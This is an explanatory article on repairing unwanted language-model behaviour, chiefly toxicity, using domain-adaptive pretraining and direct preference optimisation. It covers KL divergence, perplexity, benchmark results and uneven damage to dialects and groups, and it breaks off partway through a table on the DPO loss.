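# Domain-adaptive pretraining and direct preference optimisation as ways to repair language model behaviour

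## What does it mean to repair a language model's behaviour?

Repairing a language model means changing its weights after training to remove one specific unwanted behaviour while leaving the rest of its behaviour unchanged. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers, set during training, that determine which text the model produces. Developers use repair when they discover a fault late and retraining from scratch would cost far more than the fault seems to justify. For example, the model may continue harmless sentences with abuse, or agree with whatever a user asserts (sycophancy).

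Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) can repair a model by continuing its original training on text that shows the wanted behaviour. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the model on pairs of responses to the same prompt, one better and one worse. Either method can damage behaviour it was not meant to change, so researchers often keep the repaired model close to a frozen copy of the original, called the reference model. This constraint is built into DPO but optional in DAPT. Researchers usually measure closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence.

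### Prediction, loss and perplexity

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. To generate text, software picks a token using these probabilities, appends it and runs the model again. In training, the model makes the same kind of prediction on existing text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights so that the token that really came next gets more probability.

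Training lowers the negative log-likelihood (NLL), which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. For example, a toy model with a three-word vocabulary might continue "Tomorrow we expect" with "rain" at probability 0.7, "snow" at 0.2 and "fog" at 0.1. The NLL is then about 0.36 if the next word in the text is "rain" and about 2.30 if it is "fog".

Perplexity is the exponential of the mean negative log-likelihood (NLL) per token on a test text, and a higher value means worse prediction. Before any repair, Imtiaz, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *IRepair*, measured a perplexity of 17.40 on Wikipedia text for GPT-2 XL, a 1.6-billion-parameter model from OpenAI. A model that always spread its probability evenly over 17 tokens, including the correct one, would have about the same perplexity.

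### Before training, after training and at runtime

A developer who wants less toxic output can act at three points. The earliest is the pretraining data, where filtering out abusive text gives the model less of it to imitate. An existing model would have to be retrained from scratch to benefit.

The latest point at which behaviour can be repaired is runtime, while the model is producing text. Runtime controls leave the weights alone and change the prompt, the choice of tokens or the finished output. In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) tested several on a small version of GPT-2. Without any control, 88% of toxic prompts led to at least one toxic continuation. A word filter, which sets the probability of listed swearwords and slurs to zero, reduced this only to 81%. PPLM, which uses a toxicity classifier to push the model's internal activations away from abuse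 as it writes, reduced it to 49%. However, PPLM was run on only a tenth of the prompts, and with 10 continuations per prompt instead of 25, which gave a toxic one fewer chances to appear. It also took 14 seconds per continuation, against 0.2 seconds for plain GPT-2.

Repair is a middle option between these two. It takes one training run, much shorter than the original, and the model then runs at its normal speed. Imtiaz and colleagues also argue that runtime methods often treat symptoms and leave the cause in place. This fairly describes a word filter, but changing the weights does not by itself guarantee that the cause is gone.

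### A term from software engineering

The word "repair" comes from research on tools that fix computer programs without human help. *Automatic Software Repair* (Monperrus, 2018), a survey of that field, defines repair as turning an unacceptable behaviour of a program into an acceptable one, according to some specification. Monperrus preferred the word to "healing" or "patching" because a program has something mechanical about it. Repair in this sense needs a bug oracle to detect the unwanted behaviour and a regression oracle to detect anything the fix has broken. In GenProg, a system for repairing C programs, a failing test serves as the bug oracle and the tests that already pass serve as the regression oracle. GenProg deletes, adds and replaces pieces of code in search of a version that passes all the tests.

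Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Search Based Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, applied the idea to image classifiers. Their tool, Arachne, selects weights that probably contribute to a mistake and searches for new values. It scores each candidate on how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it leaves intact. They left open whether a trained network can contain a "fault" at all, since its misbehaviour emerges from training, whereas faults in code are introduced by people.

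For language models, Imtiaz and colleagues borrowed two further techniques, fault localisation and program slicing (isolating the statements that can affect a given result). At each training step, their method, IRepair, finds the transformer block (one of the model's stacked layers) most sensitive to the faulty examples and trains only that block. *An Empirical Study of Sample Selection Strategies for Large Language Model Repair* (Li and Wang, 2025) introduces repair in this narrow sense, as changing only the components responsible for an error. But three of the five repair methods it tests, DPO and DAPT with and without a KL penalty, update every weight, so in practice the word covers both targeted and full updates.

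Other researchers use different names for the same work. Gehman and colleagues called it detoxification. *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms* (Lee, Bai and colleagues, 2024) calls it alignment. Li and Wang also use "post-hoc alignment", and "realignment" is another variant. Detoxification addresses a single fault, whereas alignment usually covers everything people want from a model's behaviour. "Repair" suits a developer who wants to correct one fault and leave the rest of the model's behaviour unchanged.

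### Two aims that depend on the same weights

A repair therefore has two aims: to remove the fault, and to limit drift, meaning any change in the model's behaviour that the repair did not aim at. Imtiaz and colleagues set out three collections of text that can serve these aims:

- Faulty responses show what the model should stop producing, each with the prompt that brings it out.
- Good responses answer the same prompts in the way the developer wants.
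- Normal text has nothing to do with the fault, and developers use it to check or preserve the model's ordinary behaviour.

DAPT needs only the good responses, while DPO needs a good and a faulty response to each prompt, called a preference pair. The KL penalty that some researchers add to DAPT also needs normal text.

Normal text should resemble the model's original training data, which a developer may not have. Imtiaz and colleagues had each model generate a substitute. They prompted it with only the start-of-text marker, collected about 15,000 samples, and discarded the approximately 1.2% that an automatic classifier rated as more toxic than not.

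The two aims conflict because the weights that make an insult likely after one prompt also help to produce grammar, quotation and plain description after others. A training step that lowers the insult's probability also affects those other outputs. Confining the repair to a small part of the network does not reliably prevent this. According to *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021), changing a single weight can affect a network's output globally, so limiting how many weights change does not limit how much the behaviour changes. *NeuRecover* (2022) identifies a related weakness in Arachne, which uses only misclassified inputs to choose which weights to change. If correctly classified inputs depend on some of the same weights, the repair may cause the network to misclassify them.

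Imtiaz and colleagues encountered this conflict while tuning the learning rate, which sets how large a step each training update takes. They found by trial and error that a higher rate tended to improve the repair but make the model worse in general. Methods differ in how much ordinary performance they lose for a given amount of correction, and comparing them requires a measure of drift.

### Measuring drift with KL divergence

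The KL divergence compares two probability distributions over the same options. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. To get the KL from distribution A to distribution B, take for each option x the logarithm of A's probability divided by B's, weight it by A's probability, and add up the results:

KL(A ‖ B) = Σ A(x) · ln( A(x) / B(x) )

If the three-word weather model above is the reference, and a repair aimed at unrelated behaviour changes its probabilities for the three words to 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, then all of that change is drift.

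| Word | Reference | Repaired | Term in KL from repaired to reference | Term in KL from reference to repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rain | 0.7 | 0.5 | −0.1682 | 0.2355 |
| snow | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.1216 | −0.0811 |
| fog | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1386 | −0.0693 |
| Sum | | | 0.092 | 0.085 |

The two sums differ because each direction averages over a different distribution. The difference is small here, as it generally is when the distributions are close, but it grows when the probability of even one word changes a lot. Suppose the repaired model gives "fog" a probability of 0.001 and splits the rest between "rain" and "snow" in their old proportions. The KL from reference to repaired is now about 0.37, because "fog" still has its old weight of 0.1 in that average. The KL from repaired to reference is only about 0.10, because "fog" has a weight of just 0.001 there. If the probability of "fog" falls to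 exactly zero, the KL from reference to repaired becomes infinite, while the KL from repaired to reference rises only to about 0.105. If the repair instead raises a word from 0.001 to 0.1, the values of 0.37 and 0.10 are swapped.

The KL from reference to repaired most heavily penalises losing behaviours the original model had, and the KL from repaired to reference most heavily penalises gaining behaviours it hardly ever showed. *Explain in Your Own Words* (2026) draws the same contrast for distillation, in which a small model learns to imitate a larger one. Machine-learning papers call the KL from the fixed distribution "forward" and the KL to it "reverse". With limited capacity, a model that minimises forward KL tends to spread over everything in the fixed distribution (mode-covering), while one that minimises reverse KL often settles on part of it (mode-seeking). *On numerical issues of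 divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) links this difference to models that are not expressive enough to match the target. A repair starts from an exact copy of the reference, where both divergences are zero, so the labels are less informative about its early steps than about where it may end up.

Ordinary training on NLL minimises forward KL. *The Probabilistic Structure of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a model would incur an infinite loss if it gave zero probability to any sequence in its training text, so it has to keep some probability on everything in the corpus. For a model trained on web pages, this includes abusive text. Imtiaz and colleagues use a reverse KL penalty, from the repaired model to the reference model. It penalises the repaired model heavily for strange new continuations of normal text and only lightly for dropping a rare but legitimate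 word.

Perplexity also measures drift, but unlike KL divergence, it depends only on the probability of the token that actually came next. If the weather text continues with "snow", the NLL improves from 1.61 under the reference model to 1.20 under the repaired model, although the KL divergence shows that the model's predictions have changed.

### Toxicity as the standard test case

Researchers have compared these methods mainly on toxicity, using the same training pairs, test prompts and automatic scorer.

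Lee and colleagues made the 24,576 training pairs with GPT-2, using sentences from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles, as prompts. For the non-toxic responses, they let GPT-2 continue each sentence by always taking the most probable token. For the toxic responses, they reversed the way PPLM is used in detoxification, steering GPT-2 towards abuse with a simple classifier they had trained on labelled internet comments. The set was easy to produce because nobody had to write corrections by hand. However, the non-toxic responses are GPT-2's ordinary output, so they show little that the model could not already do.

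The test prompts, which come from RealToxicityPrompts, are harsher. Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, with equal numbers from four bands of toxicity, then cut each sentence in half and used the first half as a prompt. For 1,225 of the prompts, all five unmodified models they tried produced highly toxic text. Many of these prompts were already toxic, and others were innocuous but ended in an opening quotation mark or a phrase such as "full of". Later studies, including those by Lee and colleagues and by Imtiaz and colleagues, use a "challenge" subset of 1,199 prompts. Li and Wang describe the subset as 50 prompts, which is the number that Imtiaz and colleagues set aside for tuning.

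A repaired model continues each challenge prompt, and the Perspective API scores the result. This classifier, from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw, rates from 0 to 1 how likely a comment is to count as "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and to drive people out of a discussion. Imtiaz and colleagues average the ratings over all the prompts and report the result, on a scale from 0 to 100, as the toxicity score. Gehman and colleagues read a single rating as the probability that a text is toxic. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API*, dispute that reading because Jigsaw normalised the ratings against an artificial data set that was half toxic. An average of 40 therefore does not mean that 40% of the continuations are toxic. According to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*, the service will close on December 31, 2026.

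To measure drift, Imtiaz and colleagues compute perplexity on two texts before and after the repair. One is the test portion of WikiText-2, about 241,000 words. It is the same kind of writing as the prompts in the training pairs, so it may miss damage that appears only on other kinds of text. The other is LAMBADA, a benchmark of passages whose last word a reader can guess only from the wider context. A repair that left the model fluent from sentence to sentence but made it worse at using longer context should raise perplexity more on LAMBADA than on WikiText-2.

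## How does domain-adaptive pretraining correct behaviour, and what does it damage?

Domain-adaptive pretraining (DAPT) uses the same loss as the model's original training, the mean NLL per token. For a text of T tokens it is

L = −(1/T) Σ ln p(yₜ | y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where yₜ is the token at position t and p is the probability that the current model gives it after the tokens before it. If the text is a response to a prompt, the prompt comes before y₁. The formula contains no term for faulty responses. A developer who wants fewer insults trains on text without insults, and the insults become rarer only as a side effect.

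### One training step

At each step, the training software takes a batch of good texts, has the model predict every token in them and computes the loss. It then calculates the gradient, which measures how fast the loss would rise or fall if each weight were increased, and adjusts every weight slightly to lower the loss.

The model's last layer gives every token in the vocabulary a score, and the softmax function turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. The gradient of the loss with respect to a token's score is the token's probability minus one if that token came next in the training text, and just its probability otherwise. A training step therefore raises the score of the token that came next and lowers all the others, with the largest decreases for the most probable ones.

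Suppose a toy model continues "My neighbour is a" with "teacher", "friend" or "moron". The table gives each word's probability before and after one training step, calculated as if the software could adjust the scores directly by half the gradient.

| Word | Before | After a text with "teacher" | After a text with "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.700 | 0.747 | 0.556 |
| friend | 0.200 | 0.166 | 0.336 |
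| moron | 0.100 | 0.087 | 0.107 |

When the good text continues with "teacher", the insult "moron" becomes less likely because the three probabilities must add up to one. When the text continues with "friend", "moron" becomes slightly more likely because the step lowers its score by only 0.05, while it lowers the score of "teacher" by 0.35.

This evens out over many texts, because the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the frequencies in the good text, where "moron" never appears. If "teacher" and "friend" appear in their old proportion of seven to two, the average training step lowers the probability of "moron". But that probability falls only as fast as training on the good text happens to shift it to other words.

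Real training changes weights rather than individual scores, and every context uses the same weights. Training on polite sentences about neighbours can therefore reduce insults in sentences that the training text never contained, but it can also cause drift.

Domain-adaptive pretraining also barely trains the model on what to write after an insult, because good text contains few or none. The correction can extend to abusive prompts only because the model processes them with the same weights that were trained on good text. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) differs here because its loss includes the faulty response.

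### From subject matter to behaviour

In *Don't Stop Pretraining*, Gururangan, Marasović and colleagues (2020) named the method and used it to teach subject matter. They took RoBERTa, a model trained to fill in masked words, and continued training separate copies on biomedical papers, computer science papers, news articles or Amazon reviews. Each copy made about one pass through its collection of 2 to 8 billion tokens. They then trained the models on labelled examples for classification tasks. On one task, working out why a computer science paper cites another, adaptation to computer science raised the F1 score (which combines precision and recall, scaled here from 0 to 100) from 63.0 to 75.4. Adapting the model to an unrelated field usually made it perform worse than no adaptation.

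The experiment also measured how much adaptation worsened RoBERTa's predictions of masked words in text similar to its original training data. The loss on this text was 1.19 before adaptation. It rose to 1.33 after training on news, 1.63 after biomedical papers, 1.82 after computer science papers and 2.07 after reviews. News did the least damage, as expected, since RoBERTa's original data included news. Reviews did the most, although they shared much of their vocabulary with the original data. Gururangan and colleagues point out that the reviews were much shorter than the other documents, so the format of the training text may matter as well as its subject.

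Later in 2020, Gehman and colleagues used DAPT to try to make GPT-2 less toxic. They used the Perspective API to score documents from an open replica of GPT-2's training data and kept the least toxic 2%. This gave them 151,915 training documents with an average toxicity score of 0.021 and none above 0.032. They trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 on these documents for three epochs, or complete passes through the data. For comparison, they trained a second copy on an equally large set of the most toxic documents, whose average score was 0.591.

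The first three rows of the table give the share of cases in which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic. The last row gives perplexity on held-out text from GPT-2's own training corpus.

| | Original GPT-2 | After non-toxic text | After toxic text |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 33% | 9% | 93% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 48% | 23% | 77% |
| Toxic prompts | 88% | 59% | 96% |
| Perplexity | 18.04 | 18.57 | 18.53 |

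DAPT removed almost three quarters of the toxic cases when there was no prompt, about half after non-toxic prompts and a third after toxic ones. This pattern fits the gap in the loss, since the correction is weakest where the context least resembles the training text. Gehman and colleagues suggest two other explanations. The model may have memorised toxic passages during pretraining, or such passages may be more salient and therefore harder to unlearn. They did not test these against each other.

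The small rise in perplexity is weak evidence that the correction changed nothing else in the model. The researchers took it as evidence that the correction had not weakened the model, but the copy trained on toxic text had almost the same perplexity, even though its behaviour had moved in the opposite direction. Perplexity on general web text can evidently stay nearly constant while a model's behaviour changes drastically.

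Recent repair studies use the name DAPT for training on far less text, and much narrower text, than Gehman and colleagues used. Imtiaz and colleagues, and Li and Wang, train on the good halves of the preference pairs described above, which are short continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The next-token loss is the same, but this training is close to supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on example responses to prompts. Results from one kind of DAPT may not carry over to the other, especially if short texts do extra damage, as they may have done to RoBERTa.

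### Larger models and self-generated text

*Exploring the Limits of Domain-Adaptive Training for Detoxifying Large-Scale Language Models* (Wang, Ping and colleagues, 2022) tested DAPT on five models with 126 million to 530 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same data. It compared two sources of non-toxic text.

For the curated text, the researchers followed Gehman and colleagues and took the least toxic 2% of a web collection, about 150,000 documents. For the self-generated text, each model wrote its own training set. In the most successful version, the model first wrote documents without any prompt. The researchers took the least toxic of these, cut them in half and used the first halves as prompts for new text. They generated 100,000 documents of up to 1,000 tokens each and kept the less toxic half. They trained on each set in the same way, for three epochs with the ordinary log-likelihood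 loss.

Each cell of the table gives the values for the original model, the model trained further on curated text, and the model trained further on self-generated text, in that order. Toxicity is again the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25. Accuracy is the average over nine tasks that the models attempted without examples, including reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning.

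| Parameters | Toxicity (%) | Perplexity | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 126 million | 57 / 37 / 30 | 17.76 / 17.97 / 19.55 | 46.7 / 46.0 / 46.3 |
| 357 million | 58 / 43 / 36 | 13.18 / 13.33 / 14.39 | 50.0 / 49.9 / 49.3 |
| 1.3 billion | 59 / 43 / 37 | 10.18 / 10.40 / 11.19 | 54.3 / 54.7 / 54.4 |
| 8.3 billion | 59 / 45 / 38 | 7.86 / 8.12 / 8.91 | 60.0 / 59.1 / 59.1 |
| 530 billion | 59 / 49 / 43 | 6.27 / 7.32 / 7.86 | 64.6 / 63.4 / 62.6 |

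The original models were about equally toxic at every size, which Wang and colleagues take as a sign that toxicity comes from the data rather than the number of parameters. Toxicity was harder to remove from larger models. Training on curated text lowered it by 20 percentage points in the smallest model and 10 in the largest, while training on self-generated text lowered it by 27 and 16 points.

Training also damaged the largest model more, even though it corrected that model's behaviour less. With curated text, perplexity rose by about 1% in the 126-million-parameter model and 17% in the 530-billion-parameter one. With self-generated text, it rose by 10% and 25%. The largest model's accuracy fell by 1.2 points with curated text and 2.0 points with self-generated text, while the smallest model's fell by less than a point with either.

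Wang and colleagues then tried to reduce the 530-billion-parameter model's toxicity further. Training on the self-generated text for five epochs instead of three brought toxicity down to 39%, but perplexity rose to 9.63 and accuracy fell to 58.8%, both worse than the untouched 8.3-billion-parameter model. Doubling the amount of self-generated text worked better, with toxicity at 41%, perplexity at 7.92 and accuracy at 62.0%. This suggests that a developer who needs a stronger correction should look for more good text before training longer on the same text.

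Changing fewer parameters helped too. An adapter is a small set of extra layers that developers add to a model and train while keeping the original weights frozen. In the largest model, adapters trained on curated text reached the same toxicity as full training, 49%, with a lower perplexity of 6.69 instead of 7.32. Adapters had no clear advantage in the 1.3-billion-parameter model.

These toxicity figures come from the Perspective API, and the researchers checked them against human judgement. They took the most toxic continuation for each of 300 prompts from 19 models, including some with runtime controls, and had five people rate each one. Across the models, the average human ratings had a correlation of 0.97 with the automatic ones. This supports the ranking of the methods but does not rule out errors on particular kinds of text, since a classifier can consistently score one dialect wrongly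 and still rank whole models correctly.

### Why a model's own text should disturb it less

In principle, training a model on text it has written itself should cause little drift. Suppose the toy model writes many continuations of "My neighbour is a" and then trains on all of them. About 70% contain "teacher", 20% "friend" and 10% "moron", matching the probabilities the model already has. The average gradient on each word's score is the word's probability minus its frequency, which is zero, so the training changes nothing on average. If the developer first removes the continuations with "moron", the training moves the model towards a distribution without the insult. In that distribution, "teacher" and "friend" keep their ratio of seven to two, although single steps can shift the ratio slightly along the way.

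Text written by people differs from the model's predictions in topic, style, length and vocabulary as well as in politeness, and DAPT trains the model on all these differences at once. Wang and colleagues trained a 1.3-billion-parameter model on online comments that people had labelled non-toxic. This raised perplexity by 1.33, more than any other training text did, and toxicity rose from 59% to 61%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the comments were not clean enough, since their average toxicity was much higher than that of the self-generated text.

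The comparison with curated web text fits the theory less well. At every model size, three epochs on self-generated text raised perplexity more than three epochs on curated text, although the self-generated set had a third as many documents. In the 1.3-billion-parameter model, perplexity rose by 1.01 with self-generated text and by 0.22 with curated text. Self-generated text clearly reduced toxicity more, however. For the 530-billion-parameter model, Wang and colleagues also compared toxicity at matching levels of perplexity. After one epoch on self-generated text, the model was substantially less toxic than it was at the same perplexity after training on curated text.

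Two features of the experiment may explain the extra perplexity. First, the models generated the training text with nucleus sampling, which at each position considers only the most probable tokens that together make up 90% of the probability. Rare words therefore appeared less often in that text than they would have under the full distribution, and training on it lowered the probability the model gave them. Human text contains such words, so perplexity on human text goes up. Second, the test favoured the curated documents, because they came from the pretraining corpus and the researchers measured perplexity on a held-out part of that corpus.

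GPT-2 generated the good responses in the standard repair data by always taking its most probable token, which departs even further from faithful sampling. In the toy example, every text would contain "teacher", and training would lower the probability of "friend" as well as "moron". Training on these texts makes the model's output less varied, even though the texts are highly likely under the model.

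Wang and colleagues give two explanations for the larger correction. Self-generated text covers the outputs to which the model assigns most of its probability, so training acts on what the model is likely to write. It also reduces exposure bias, the mismatch that arises because a model continues human-written text during training but its own text during use.

The training text can also come from a different model than the one being repaired. *UniDetox* (2025) used text distilled from GPT-2 XL to detoxify OPT-6.7B, Falcon-7B and LLaMA2-7B. It reduced toxicity more than the methods it was compared with, without new text or new settings for each model. Even text sampled directly from GPT-2 XL detoxified the other models somewhat. A developer can therefore reuse one set of good text across models, but the argument that drift will be low applies only when a model trains on its own samples.

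### Unequal damage to dialects and groups

Researchers use a classifier to choose the 150,000 non-toxic documents, so the classifier's errors affect what the model loses. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) found that the Perspective API gave toxicity scores above 0.5 to 27.9% of tweets in African-American English, against 15.4% of tweets in White-aligned English (the variety associated with white Americans). A corpus that keeps only the text with the lowest toxicity scores will probably contain little African-American English. Gehman and colleagues had warned of this when they published their DAPT results.

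Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021), in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, tested whether a detoxified model loses African-American English. They applied DAPT and three runtime methods to the medium-sized GPT-2, using online comments that people had labelled toxic or non-toxic. Such labels are known to be biased in two ways. Annotators who do not know African-American English often mistake it for abuse, and many abusive comments are about minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear disproportionately in the toxic set. DAPT trains only on the non-toxic comments, and the model becomes worse at predicting the dialect and the identity terms as well as the insults.

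The researchers measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English, on versions of the same tweets in African-American English, and on tweets that mention minorities. Perplexity rose on all three, but disproportionately on the last two, and stronger detoxification widened the gap for every method they measured this way, DAPT included. The multiples they quote come from the runtime methods:

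- PPLM, which steers the model's activations with a classifier, multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on tweets that mention minorities.
- GeDi, which combines the model's predictions with those of a second, smaller model, had the most extreme results. Before detoxification, perplexity on African-American English was about three times that on White-aligned English. At the strongest setting it was almost 400 times as high.

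These multiples therefore cannot be used as estimates for DAPT. In a separate test, crowdworkers compared continuations from each detoxified model with those from the original GPT-2, using 50 prompts in each dialect. They rated every method except DAPT as less fluent than the original. But all the detoxified models, including the DAPT one, tended to change the subject when given African-American prompts. In one example, the DAPT model continued a White-aligned tweet about confronting a man with a clause about the same man. It continued the African-American version with a fragment about wearing a dress, being in one's sixties and having a husband.

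Some of this damage may come from the choice of training text. Xu and colleagues trained on online comments and tested on tweets, and accept that this mismatch accounts for part of the rise in perplexity. A model repaired with filtered web documents might be damaged less.

Welbl and colleagues trained 1.4-billion-parameter models from scratch on web text filtered by Perspective rating, and also tested PPLM and a filter on finished outputs. None of their model results concern DAPT, but the filtered models are still informative because Gehman and colleagues' version of DAPT also starts by selecting text by Perspective rating. The strictest training-data filter kept 22% of the documents and reduced the share of toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation from 87% to 41%. It also reduced accuracy on LAMBADA from 50.1% to 34.9%, below that of an unfiltered model less than a third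 the size.

Filtering worsened the models' predictions more on African-American than on White-aligned tweets, and more on text about women than on text about men. Among ethnic groups, predictions worsened most on Wikipedia sentences about Hispanic Americans. The unfiltered model had predicted those sentences better than any others in the set, with a loss of 3.46 per token against 3.68 for sentences about European Americans, so filtering created this disadvantage.

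Automatic scores also became less reliable after the filtering. Among continuations that the Perspective API rated above 0.5, 4.1% of the unfiltered model's contained the word "gay", compared with 30.2% of the most strictly filtered model's. Much of the remaining measured toxicity now came from the classifier scoring identity terms as toxic. The same problem affected the comparison between dialects. According to the Perspective API, 22% of African-American prompts still led to a toxic continuation, against 14% of White-aligned ones, but human raters found similar, very low toxicity for both.

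Wang and colleagues later ran a similar test on DAPT, using their 1.3-billion-parameter model and self-generated text. The table gives perplexity on Wikipedia sentences about each group.

| Sentences about | Before | After | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Male actors | 11.6 | 12.7 | 9% |
| Female actors | 11.4 | 12.4 | 9% |
| European Americans | 13.9 | 15.1 | 9% |
| Asian Americans | 13.5 | 14.8 | 10% |
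| African Americans | 14.1 | 15.4 | 9% |
| Hispanic Americans | 15.6 | 17.2 | 10% |

The increases are nearly equal, a far milder result than those for filtering and runtime control. Wang and colleagues attribute the slightly larger increase for Hispanic Americans to the original model, which already predicted those sentences worst. That cannot be the general explanation, because in the experiment by Welbl and colleagues, predictions for the same group started out best and still worsened most. The test covers only writing about these groups in the standard English of Wikipedia, so it does not measure the effect on text in African-American English.

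A large bias can also produce only a small gap in perplexity. Welbl and colleagues prove this for a filter that accepts or rejects finished texts. If the filter accepts every text with probability at least ε, it raises the loss on a text of n tokens by at most −ln(ε)/n per token. A filter that accepted only one in a hundred million texts about women would remove almost all of them, yet it would add at most about 0.18 per token to the loss on a 100-token text. The proof does not cover fine-tuning, but the researchers consider similar concerns relevant to it.

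All these measurements of unequal damage date from 2021 and 2022 and come from models not trained to follow instructions. They show that detoxification can harm a model's handling of some groups' language more than others', but they don't reliably indicate how large the harm would be in a current model. The drift measurements usually used in repair studies are unlikely to reveal this harm, because a repaired model could lose much of its ability in African-American English without any visible change in its perplexity on WikiText-2.

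## How does direct preference optimisation correct behaviour?

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses, raising the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one, compared with the reference model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) proposed it as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chat models on people's judgements. In RLHF, developers first train a separate network, the reward model, to score responses as people would. They then have the language model write new responses and adjust its weights to earn higher scores. DPO needs neither the reward model nor the new responses. In theory, it reaches the same goal with a single loss on a stored set of preference pairs.

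### From preferences to a loss

The derivation starts from the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It assumes that every response y to a prompt x has a hidden numerical quality, its reward r(x, y). The probability that a person prefers one response to another depends only on the difference between their rewards:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = exp r(x, y₁) / ( exp r(x, y₁) + exp r(x, y₂) ) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

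Here σ is the logistic function, σ(u) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵘ), which turns any number into a probability. Two responses with equal rewards are each preferred half the time, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is preferred about 88% of the time.

Given the rewards, RLHF looks for the language model p that makes this quantity as large as possible:

average reward of p's responses − β · KL(p ‖ p_ref)

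The reference model is p_ref, and the KL divergence runs from the trained model to the reference. Without the KL term, the optimal model would put all its probability on the highest-scoring response to each prompt. Rafailov and colleagues include the term to keep responses varied and to keep the language model near text similar to the reward model's training data, because the reward model is accurate only on such text. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the reference.

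This problem has an exact solution. Both parts are averages over responses drawn from p, so they combine into the average of r(x, y) − β ln( p(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ). A little algebra turns that average into β ln Z(x) − β · KL(p ‖ p*), where

p*(y|x) = p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x)

and Z(x) is the sum of p_ref(y|x) · exp( r(x, y) / β ) over all possible responses, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) does not depend on p, and the KL divergence is smallest when p equals p*. The best model is therefore p*, the reference model with every response reweighted according to its reward.

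In the toy example "My neighbour is a", the reference probabilities were 0.7 for "teacher", 0.2 for "friend" and 0.1 for "moron". Suppose "teacher" and "friend" have a reward of 0, "moron" has a reward of −0.3, and β is 0.1. The reference probability of "moron" is then multiplied by exp(−3), or about 0.05, and after normalisation the new probabilities are 0.773, 0.221 and 0.006. The ideal solution almost eliminates the insult and keeps "teacher" and "friend" in their original ratio of seven to two.

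Nobody can compute p* directly for a real model, because Z(x) covers every possible response. Rafailov and colleagues avoided this by solving the equation for the reward:

r(x, y) = β ln( p*(y|x) / p_ref(y|x) ) + β ln Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term with Z(x) cancels. The last step puts the model in training, p, in the place of p* and makes the recorded preferences as probable as possible. For a chosen response y⁺ and a rejected response y⁻, the loss is

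L = −ln σ( β ln( p(y⁺|x) / p_ref(y⁺|x) ) − β ln( p(y⁻|x) / p_ref(y⁻|x) ) )

The implicit reward of a response is β ln( p / p_ref ). The margin is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's reward, and the loss falls as the margin grows.

Repair data often fits the assumptions of this derivation poorly. Rafailov and colleagues describe sampling both responses from the reference model and asking people which is better. In the standard toxicity pairs, a classifier steered GPT-2 towards the rejected responses, and nobody compared the two responses in each pair. The abusive response is also always the rejected one, which implies an infinite difference in reward under the Bradley–Terry model. The loss never reaches zero, so training would widen the margin indefinitely unless the developer stopped it. Lee and colleagues stopped when the loss on held-out pairs no longer improved,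 after about a quarter of their pairs.

### One training step

The gradient of the loss for one pair is

∇L = −β · σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) · [ ∇ ln p(y⁺|x) − ∇ ln p(y⁻|x) ]

where r̂ is the implicit reward. Training moves the weights against the gradient, and each factor has a separate effect:

- The term ∇ ln p(y⁺|x) pushes the chosen response's probability up, as DAPT does with good text.
- The term −∇ ln p(y⁻|x) pushes the rejected response's probability down.
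- The factor σ( r̂(y⁻) − r̂(y⁺) ) weights the pair. It is 0.5 at the start, when the model is identical to the reference and both implicit rewards are zero. It rises towards 1 if the model comes to rank the pair the wrong way round, and falls towards 0 as the margin grows. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate into useless text without this factor.
- The coefficient β scales the whole step and, through the implicit rewards, also affects how quickly the weighting changes.

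In the previous section's toy calculation, a DAPT step changed the scores of all three words. A DPO step raises the chosen word's score and lowers the rejected word's score by the same amount. Other words' scores stay the same because their changes cancel out. The table shows the probabilities after a change of 0.5 in each direction.

| Word | Before | "Teacher" chosen over "moron" | "Friend" chosen over "moron" |
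|---|---|---|---|
| teacher | 0.700 | 0.816 | 0.642 |
| friend | 0.200 | 0.141 | 0.302 |
| moron | 0.100 | 0.043 | 0.056 |

Unlike in the DAPT example, "moron" becomes less likely whichever good word the pair contains. Real steps differ in size, so the table indicates only their direction.

### How the loss can improve while the chosen response gets worse

The loss depends on the difference between the changes in the two responses' log-probabilities, not on their final values. Suppose that β is 0.1 and that, before training, the chosen response has a log-probability of −20 and the rejected one −18. These are natural logarithms, which are easier to read than the tiny probabilities of whole responses. The table compares two possible results of training.

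| | Before training | Chosen response gains | Chosen response loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability, chosen | −20 | −19 | −23 |
| Log-probability, rejected | −18 | −22 | −26 |
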